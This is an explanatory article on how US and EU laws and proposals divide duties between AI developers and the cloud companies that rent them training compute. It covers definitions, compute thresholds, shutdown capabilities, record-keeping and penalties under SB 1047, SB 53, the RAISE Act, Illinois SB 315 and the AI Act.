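# Cloud providers' duties in AI training compared with the developer's

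## Who takes part in a large training run, and what does each party control?

A large AI model is the product of a training run, a computation in which thousands of specialized chips process a body of data for weeks or months and adjust the billions of numbers (the weights) that make up the model. The company that designs the model often rents those chips from another company. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have begun to give the two parties different duties. The developer, which decides on and directs the training, is responsible for the model. The compute provider, which supplies computing power to others without directing what they train, has narrower duties. Laws, bills and proposed rules would require it to identify its customers, keep records, report some customers to a government and, in some cases, be able to cut off service. Cloud companies such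 as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known compute providers.

Whether that is a sensible split depends a good deal on what each party knows and can do while a model is in training.

### A rented run, from contract to finished model

Take an imaginary developer that wants to train a new model and owns no chips. It begins by signing for capacity, and a real contract gives an idea of the terms. Since May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has rented from SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers and also trains the rival Grok models. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the two companies' securities filings side by side. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side may end it on 90 days' notice, but only after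 fixed periods that run to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. (Anthropic wanted the first of this capacity mainly to serve its users, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, so the run imagined here borrows the terms and nothing else.)

The provider then installs and tests the machines, connects them in one fast network and gives the developer's staff login credentials. From then on the developer works remotely. Its engineers copy in the training data, load their own code and try short runs to find mistakes before the full run.

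Once the main run starts, the developer's software spreads the work over all the chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results over the network, the software adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Chips and cables fail often in a cluster of this size, so the software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. When a machine fails, the provider's technicians replace it and the developer restarts from the last checkpoint. Meanwhile, the developer's researchers watch the model's error rate and test what it can do. They may change the data, go back to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run.

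When training ends, the developer has a file of weights, which it can copy to another provider's machines for further training, safety tests and release. The provider has a record of how many chips the developer used and for how long. It sends an invoice and assigns the machines to the next job. The provider does not need to know the model's name or purpose at any stage.

### What each party decides, sees and can stop

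A large training run involves other companies besides the developer and the cloud provider, and a big developer deals with several of them directly. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists Anthropic's computing costs as fees to cloud companies, data center space, equipment leases and energy.

| Party | Decides | Sees | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The design of the chip and whom to sell it to | Its orders, and little after delivery | Future sales and support |
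| Data center owner | Site, power, cooling and tenants | Power draw and who enters the building | Electricity and physical access |
| Compute provider | Which customers to accept and which machines they get | Accounts, bills, hardware use and faults | A customer's access, in whole or in part |
| Reseller | Whom to rent on to | Its own customers' accounts and bills | Those customers' access |
| Developer | Model, data, code, length of the run, release | The whole run, including what the model can do | The run and the release |

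The chip maker's influence mostly ends at the sale. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) base much of their case for regulating cloud access on the fact that a provider can shut off rented access at any stage and always knows how much each customer uses, whereas nobody can take back a chip after export.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary provider already holds billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Without direct access to a customer's code and data, however, it cannot check what the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Providers routinely close accounts and can also reduce a customer's capacity, but they have no ready way to block a single model. The provider secures the building, hardware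 and network, while the customer is responsible for the security of its own data, staff and passwords.

A cloud provider's right to end the contract gives it little power to stop a training run. Under a termination clause like the one between SpaceX and Anthropic, a provider that gave notice on the first day of a 90-day run would have to keep supplying the chips until the run ended. To stop the run sooner, it would have to suspend the developer's access, and whether it may do that depends on its terms of service and the law.

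Resellers, which rent computing capacity from a cloud provider and rent it on to others, make it harder for the provider to know who is training a model. The provider's records list the reseller as the customer, and the developer's name may appear only in the reseller's records. It can be just as hard for outsiders to tell who owns the hardware. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, in Hindustan Times, describes some recent deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom backs the debt. That company legally owns the hardware but may well have no engineers who inspect it.

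### Four ways of renting

Most large customers rent processing, storage and networking and run the software they choose on it, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). How much the provider knows depends on the type of service.

The cheapest form of rented computing is the shared virtual machine. The provider's software divides one physical computer among several customers, each of whom seems to have their own. This software runs directly beneath the customer's work, measures use minute by minute, and can pause or delete a virtual machine at once. But the provider may have a very large number of these customers, many of whom signed up online with a credit card, and it knows little about most of them.

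A customer can instead rent whole dedicated machines and install its own operating system, so the provider has no layer of software between the customer and the chips. The provider still controls the power supply, the network and the low-level management tools it uses to restart or reclaim a machine. It can therefore switch the machine off, but it has less information about what the machine is doing.

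Developers normally do a large training run on a reserved cluster, which is thousands of machines on one network that a single customer holds for months or years. The provider may have no software inside the machines, but it knows the customer far better than in the other cases because the two companies have negotiated for months. It knows the number and type of chips, where they are and when the customer wants them, and its technicians deal with faults. It does not know what the customer is using the cluster for, since the same machines can train one large model, train twenty small ones, or run a model that answers questions from the public.

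Under a managed service, the provider runs part of the job. Its software may assign the work to chips, restart it after a failure and store the checkpoints. In the fullest version, the customer supplies only data and a few settings. The provider then sees how many chips each job uses and for how long, and can cancel one job without affecting the rest of the account. It may also hold the code and the weights, which makes it hard to say that it only supplies machines. Heim and colleagues count a platform service as compute provision if the customer still has enough freedom to decide what to run, but exclude services that only give access to a ready-made model.

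### Counting the computation

Laws need a way to tell a large run from a small one, and most of them use the number of calculations. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total for a run is

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the figure on its data sheet. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

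A common compute threshold in American rules, that is, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies, is 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for this work, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose the developer achieves 40% of that and trains for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Then

32,500 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 10^26

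so the run takes about 32,500 chips. The answer moves with the assumptions. On 8-bit numbers the H100's peak doubles, to the 1,979 trillion a second in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and half as many chips would do if the developer still achieved 40%. A threshold that simply counts operations treats the two runs alike.

The provider records the 16-bit run as 70 million chip-hours. As Egan and Heim point out, providers bill in chip-hours, which convert into operations, so three of the four terms in the calculation are on the invoice or the data sheet. The provider doesn't know the fourth, the share of peak performance the chips achieved, but assuming 100% gives it an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^26 operations. At $1.95 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would cost about $137 million.

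### Who rents and who owns in 2026

A project the size of the example is no longer large for the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The example's 32,500 chips are less than 2% of the central estimate. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are about 1.6 million and 1.2 million, also with wide margins.

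OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own very large fleets of chips, although Meta has also signed deals to rent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

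Several companies both supply computing capacity and use it themselves. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other internal work and outside customers, including Anthropic. It also rents capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out capacity there to Anthropic. By November, such rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's income, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

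Anthropic is moving some way toward ownership. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for five years. It is not obvious which of these companies a law should call the compute provider.

### Where the two roles run together

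A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider, so a rule that requires providers to identify their customers doesn't cover it. Heim and colleagues would treat the in-house fleet as a compute provider, so that a company could not escape the rule by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim thought this could be desirable but left it for further research. It would at least produce records, but the company would be keeping them on itself, and providers are involved largely to provide an independent check on the developer.

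A cloud provider that also trains its own models can act as a check on other developers, but it has a conflict of interest. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers compete with it, could put their own computing needs first and may "gain insight" into its business. Requiring such providers to collect more information about customers' training would show them more of a rival's work, and requiring them to cut customers off could give them power over a competitor's training run. But a provider that has invested heavily in a developer also has reason not to report or stop it. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $18 billion and Google's at about $23 billion.

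The same chips can also serve a provider's customers at one time and its own models at another. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. A provider's duties might therefore apply to the chips in one quarter and a developer's in the next, which is an argument for basing duties on what a company is doing with the chips rather than on what kind of company it is.

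Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its software assigns jobs to different suppliers' chips. Each supplier may therefore see only part of Anthropic's work, with training and work serving customers mixed together.

Any law that assigns duties to developers and cloud providers has to settle three questions. Who is the developer when one company writes the code, another runs part of the job and a third owns the chips? What duties does the cloud provider have if it knows who the customer is and how many chip-hours they use, but doesn't know what model they are training? Whose law applies when the developer, the data center and the model's users may all be in different countries?

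## Who counts as the developer, and what must the developer do?

Four laws now place duties on the developer of a large model: the European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature rewrote in early 2026, and Illinois' SB 315 of July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share a core template and much of their wording. Who counts as the developer depends mainly on who trained the model or initiated its training under the state laws, and on who released it under the EU law.

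### The wording of the definitions

The AI Act calls the responsible party the "provider", which here means the developer of the model, not the cloud provider. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks), or has one developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, for money or free of charge. A company can therefore be the provider of a model that another firm built entirely for it. A company that builds a model itself is not a provider until it releases the model.

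California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Because intent is enough, a developer that starts a large enough run is covered well before the run passes 10^26 operations.

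New York's definition matches California's word for word, judging by A. 9449, the Assembly companion of the bill the governor signed to amend the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a shorter definition, which covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the required computing power but omits the words about intention. A developer halfway through its first very large run could therefore argue in Illinois that no frontier model exists yet. The word "initiates" weakens that argument, but Illinois lacks the wording that rules it out in California and New York.

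A company that only supplies compute falls outside all four definitions. It does not develop a model, have one developed or release one, so it does not meet the AI Act's definition. The three state definitions use the word "trained", which could very loosely describe the owner of the chips. But the California and New York definitions also require that the developer "used" computing power to train the model, and a cloud company sells that power for others to use. The customer also initiates the training run. The operative sections of the state laws give cloud companies no duties, and SB 53 mentions a cloud only in connection with CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California may build. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) takes the same view of companies that merely "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications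 on top of" other people's models. Hosting a finished model is a little different from hosting its training, but the same reasoning applies.

In New York and Illinois, the penalty for not filing a disclosure statement probably applies only to large frontier developers, although its wording is broader. Both states require such a developer to file the statement, with its identity, owners and contacts, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The penalty is $1,000 a day, and it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. A cloud company that runs a model for a customer arguably operates it, but the company has to file only if it is itself a large frontier developer.

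A company could in principle count as the developer because it initiated the training run, directed it, owns the resulting model or released it. Initiating the run is enough in the three states. In the EU, a company must release the model to count as the developer, whereas in the states release only triggers some of the duties. None of the definitions mentions directing the run, which is probably what most people mean by developing a model, so a court would have to read it into "develops" or "trained". Ownership matters little. A company that buys a finished model's weights in the United States has not trained the model, and the seller is still a person who "has trained" it. However, New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners.

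### What the developer owes

The AI Act classifies models by the computation used to train them. The European Commission treats training above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also produce language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties. The states use revenue as well as computation to classify developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

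New York's original version would have used computation to define the upper tier as well. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue. This keeps some small companies with very large training runs out of the upper tier. A cloud provider's records could have helped to show which developers were in that tier under the original test, but they are no longer enough to establish it.

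| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | In a voluntary code | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Published from January 2028 |
| Incident report | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
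| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, in part 2028 |

Until the end of 2026, then, only the European and Californian duties bind anyone.

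Documentation is the basic duty in the EU. The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, including the amount of computation and energy used, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to do so properly, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The states require much less of an ordinary frontier developer. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with information most developers would put on a product page anyway, namely the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company.

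Developers in the upper tier have more demanding duties. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 line or learning that it will cross it, which can happen while the model is still in training. The three states rely on a frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and who decides on release. The developer writes the framework and chooses its own danger levels, but once the framework is public, failing to follow it is a violation.

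The state laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must summarize their assessments of these risks in the transparency report. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, so the laws cover even models that haven't been released to the public. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", and that still seems fair. The three laws require a developer to explain its safety decisions and keep to them, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must stop.

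The developer's security duties apply even when a cloud provider controls the machines. A large developer's framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", and the staff of a rented data center are external parties. The AI Act goes further and requires adequate protection for both a systemic-risk model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". Since the provider secures the building and network of a rented cluster, the developer can meet this duty only by choosing a secure provider and writing security terms into the contract. If the provider breaks those terms, the developer is still the one that answers to the Commission.

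Incident reporting has a similar gap. If an intruder copies a model's weights from a rented cluster, the cloud provider may notice first. No clause requires it to tell the developer anything, so again that depends on the contract. In California the developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois it has 72 hours, starting at the latest when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. In all three states, the theft of weights is reportable as such only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter here, since developers that sign it agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

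Only Illinois requires an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and examines the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test the model. This is narrower than the safety audit of frontier models that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out a cloud provider that holds shares in the developer. The auditor may see whatever materials it reasonably needs, but the law does not entitle it to a cloud provider's own records, such as those showing how long the chips ran.

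The fines differ far more than the duties. For a developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum is €300 million. California's $1 million is less than 1% of the $137 million that the imagined training run of 10^26 operations would cost in rented chips. Moreover, the three states' fines for breaking the reporting and transparency rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller one has to publish its transparency report and report incidents like the others, but the section on civil penalties doesn't mention it. (In California, an employee whom it punishes for raising a safety concern can still sue.)

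### Suppliers to the developer under the AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act includes a rule about a developer's suppliers for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. A company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for such a system must make a written agreement with the system's provider about the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The preamble's examples include services for training a model.

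It is unclear whether this article covers compute providers. "Services" is broad, and renting out chips to train the model inside a hiring system is a service for model training. But the article covers services "used or integrated in" the system, which is a poor description of chips that the developer handed back months before the system went on sale. The article also applies only to high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent, so the article doesn't help a developer that is training a large general-purpose model. Even on the broadest reading, a compute provider would have to agree a contract with its customer, but would not have to identify that customer or report it to a government.

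In practice, the developer has to bargain for what it needs. For example, its technical file includes an energy figure, but the data center owner meters the electricity. If the lease doesn't cover the meter readings, the developer may have to estimate its consumption from the chips it used, which the Act allows.

### Four cases at the boundary

Suppose a bank pays a specialist contractor to train a very large model, which the bank will release under its own name. In the EU the bank is the provider, because it had the model developed and placed it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* of July 2025 confirm this reading with a similar example. The contractor has no duties as a provider unless it also releases the model. In the three states both companies may be frontier developers, since the contractor trained the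 model and the bank initiated the training. If so, both would have to report an incident, for example, because the laws have no rule for dividing the work between them. The contractor might reply that the duties concern a developer's own models ("its frontier models") and that this one belongs to the bank. That argument would indirectly make ownership part of the test, and it's hard to say whether a court would accept it.

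The developer is harder to identify when a consortium trains the model. The Commission's guidelines usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, but the consortium itself may be one, depending on the facts of each case. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a consortium can clearly be a frontier developer there. SB 53's definitions do not explain the word "person". Deciding whose revenue counts is harder still. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If five companies, each with $2 billion in revenue, formed a new venture with equal shares to train one model, none of them would control the venture, so they would not be its affiliates. The venture itself would have had no revenue the year before. If it alone counted as the developer,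 it would not be a large one and would avoid the framework, the audit and the fines. A regulator could answer that the five companies are a group acting in concert with $10 billion in combined revenue, or that each of them initiated the training in its own right. Both arguments seem sound to a layman, but the text does not require either conclusion.

If one of the five in the consortium is a cloud company that provides chips in return for its share and takes part in decisions about the model, it looks like a member of the group rather than just a supplier, as it would be if it charged a fee for the same chips.

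If a cloud provider's engineers only replace broken machines and restart a customer's training run from the last checkpoint, they are maintaining equipment, and nobody would say that they trained the model. But the customer may also ask them to tune the software that spreads the work across the chips, then to advise on why the error rate has jumped, and eventually to choose the settings or the mix of data themselves. At some point the provider becomes much like the bank's contractor, but the state laws do not define that point. A sensible reading of "trained" would depend more on who makes the decisions that shape the model than on who puts in the hours of labor. The question hardly arises in the EU, because the provider's engineers can do all of this without the company releasing anything under its own name.

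New York's RAISE Act does not prevent a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for an alleged harm. A developer facing a penalty could therefore blame its cloud provider's engineers, even though the Act places no duty on the provider.

A cloud provider that initiates and trains its own model is a frontier developer in all three states once the training run is large enough. Affiliates' revenue counts towards a developer's size, so a laboratory that earns little is still a large developer if a rich cloud company controls it. In the EU, the company becomes a provider when it places the model on the market, which normally includes building the model into one of its own public products. A model used only for internal work can stay outside the EU rules, but the American duties on internal use would apply. Even if the company trains its own models, its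 rental business still has no duties to its customers' regulators under these four laws.

### A company that changes someone else's model

Many companies take a model that another developer has released and train it further. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 10^26 operations, or 90 days on 32,500 H100 chips as in the earlier example, the modification would have to take more than 30 days on the same cluster. Few modifications come near that today. A company that passes the threshold must document only its own modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on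 the duties that apply to such models.

The modifying company may not know how much computation was used to train the original model, since developers often keep that figure secret. In that case, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a third of the real figure is 10^26, about thirty times the substitute. A company that can make a decent estimate of the original model's computation therefore has good reason to do so.

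The state laws have no fraction. They count the computation of the original run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well when a company keeps improving its own model, but the text allows two readings when the original came from someone else. On the narrower reading, a company is a frontier developer only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. The words "the person has used" in the California and New York laws support this reading. The broader reading adds the original developer's computation to the total, so a startup that did a modest amount of fine-tuning on a very large open model would become a frontier developer. Illinois' shorter definition lacks the words "the person has used", which makes it somewhat easier to read the broader way.

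| Original model | Added by the modifying company | Over the EU's one-third line? | Over 10^26 on its own computation? | Over 10^26 with the original included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | No (17%) | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes (40%) | Yes | Yes |
| 2.4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | Yes (38%) | No | No |

The narrower reading is more plausible. The California Legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the broader reading would burden many of them. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed the question explicitly. In a version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed in 2024, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model produced a new covered model.

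A more basic objection to all of these thresholds is that the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor indicator of how dangerous the modification is. Removing the safety training from an open model takes very little computing power, and the result may be far riskier than a model trained for weeks to use Portuguese. The Commission calls its fraction indicative and can consider other facts, while the state laws set a fixed number.

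A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and those rules could clarify what counts as training a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, although only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature told the department to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The cloud provider's bills are the obvious records to check for a training run on rented computers, but SB 53 does not require the provider to keep them or show them to anyone.

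## What have lawmakers asked of companies that only supply the compute?

In 2024, a year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made cloud providers keep records of large customers and show those records to the state's Attorney General on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The same year, the US Commerce Department proposed two sets of rules. One would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any large models those customers trained. The other would have required reports from developers and from the owners of large clusters. Commerce does not appear to have finalized either. Most of what lawmakers have asked of compute providers has therefore not taken effect, but the three texts show in some detail what their drafters thought a provider could do.

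### The two sides of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, passed both houses at the end of August 2024. It applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. For a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Section 22603 set out the developer's duties, and section 22604 set out those of "a person that operates a computing cluster".

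| | Developer (section 22603) | Cluster operator (section 22604) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the duties | Before it begins to train a covered model | When a customer uses enough compute to train one |
| Identity, payment and purpose | No such check | Obtain all three, with an email address and phone number |
| Intention to train a covered model | No such check | Assess whether the customer has it |
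| Access | Protect the model against intruders and misuse | Log the customer's internet addresses and the time of each access |
| Records | Keep the safety protocol and test results while the model is available and for five years after | Keep records of the checks for seven years |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the training and the models it controls, and describe when it would | Be able to shut down the customer's resources |
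| Safety of the model | Test it, take reasonable care, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | No duty |
| Attorney General | Report incidents within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance | Hand over records on request |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No duty |

Nearly all of the operator's duties concerned the customer, while the developer's were nearly all about the model. An operator did not have to test anything, read any code or judge whether the model was dangerous. It also did not have to find out who owned the customer, and it could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's name.

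The only judgment the bill required of an operator was whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The purpose of that judgment is unclear, since an operator that concluded the customer did intend to train one did not have to refuse the customer, notify the state or ask whether the customer had a safety protocol. It had to keep a record, which the Attorney General might request. The check would mainly have helped investigators find out who had trained a model, and where, after something had gone wrong.

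The draft of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June 2024 also required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule and barred unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct over price or access. It still allowed discounts for public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. These rules would have given some protection to a developer renting from a rival, as Anthropic does from Google and SpaceX, but the bill no longer included them by August.

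### Which customers and clusters the bill covered

The operator's duties depended on how much computing power a customer used, regardless of its purpose. A contract like Anthropic's with SpaceX would have triggered them even if every chip were used to answer users' questions. The operator therefore did not have to detect training before its duties began, but it had to check many customers that were not training anything.

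The threshold was lower for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of peak speed, that takes about 21 million chip-hours on H100s, which cost about $41 million at the $1.95 an hour used earlier. An operator cannot easily know whether a customer already has a covered model to fine-tune, so a cautious operator would probably have checked every customer buying that much compute.

If a customer "repeatedly" used that much compute, the operator had to revalidate the customer's details and reassess its intentions before each use. That makes sense for a customer that rents a cluster for three months and comes back the next year, but less sense for a developer that holds the same cluster for two years and moves from one training run to another without telling anyone.

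The definition of a cluster left out some operators whose machines could train a covered model. A cluster was a set of machines on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that maximum takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak. A network just under that size could train a covered model in about a month. The run in the earlier example reached 10^26 operations in 90 days with 32,500 chips. If those chips were the entire network, their operator would have had no duties under section 22604, although the developer would still have had all of its own. If they were part of a network of 110,000 chips, the operator would have had to run the checks.

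But the bill didn't specify a number format, so the threshold depends on which of the chip's advertised speeds one uses. At the 8-bit peak, it falls to about 50,500 chips. Nvidia also advertises a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. This doubles the peak again and lowers the threshold to about 25,300 chips, so the 32,500 in the example would count as a cluster. The words "theoretical maximum" may favor the sparse figure, but an operator would have wanted a regulator to confirm it.

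Section 22604 had no rule for resellers, so an operator could have accurately recorded a reseller's identity and business purpose without knowing who was training a model. The section also did not apply to a company that trained on its own chips, though the developer's duties would still have applied to it.

### A shutdown switch without instructions

Both the developer and the operator had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail when it would do so, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Section 22604 required the operator to have the capability but did not specify when to use it, who could order a shutdown or what to consider first.

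The gap became more serious as the bill developed. In the June draft, the operator had to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. By August, the clause covered any resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". Stopping a training run mostly loses the developer time and money, but stopping a model in service may also hurt hospitals, banks and others that rely on it, and only the developer had an express duty to consider them.

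The most likely reason for a shutdown was probably a court order. The bill did not let the Attorney General order a shutdown without going to court, but the Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction. The June draft had expressly listed a court-ordered full shutdown among the remedies for harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had lost control of its own systems might also have asked the operator for help.

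Section 22604 did not protect an operator from a claim for breach of contract if it cut off a customer on its own judgment and the danger turned out to be imaginary. Because operators would have faced this considerable risk and had no duty to act, most would presumably have waited for a judge.

### Penalties on a $100 million run

The developer's maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power for a run for a first violation and 30% for a later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, roughly the minimum for a newly trained covered model, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

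| | Developer | Cluster operator |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Later violation | $30 million | $100,000 |
| Limit for related violations | None stated | $10 million |
| Harm or imminent danger required | Yes | No |

The developer's maximum penalty for a first violation is 200 times the operator's. The operator's maximum of $50,000 is 0.05% of what its customer paid for the run, and the operator would have to commit about a hundred related violations to reach the $10 million limit.

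The developer's percentage penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. An operator could have been penalized for failing to keep access logs even if its customer was harmless, while a developer that never wrote a safety protocol could not have faced the percentage penalty until that failure caused such harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could also seek damages and punitive damages for any violation, and the bill set no limit on those.

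For operators, a court would more likely have applied the specific amounts in the next part of the section than the 10% rule. The 10% rule could still be read as covering operators, because the clause doesn't use the word "developer" and refers to "a violation" that causes harm.

After the veto, California passed SB 53, which keeps the plan for CalCompute and a weaker version of the developer's duties but drops the duties of private cluster operators.

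### Commerce's proposal on foreign customers

The federal proposal of January 2024 grew out of concern about hackers. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to write identification and record-keeping rules for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service to foreigners. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, compared these requirements to the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers could rent American servers, use them to spy or steal data, and quickly move to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track who their customers were.

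President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, also required the Commerce Department to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers' customers. Commerce also had to make American providers report when a foreigner used their machines to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in one proposal.

Commerce's rule was much broader than SB 1047. It set no minimum size for the identity checks, so they applied to a free trial as well as to a cluster of 100,000 chips. The rule covered shared virtual machines, dedicated machines, managed services and some services unrelated to AI, such as networks that deliver web pages. An American reseller had the same duties as an American provider, but a provider's foreign subsidiary had none of its own.

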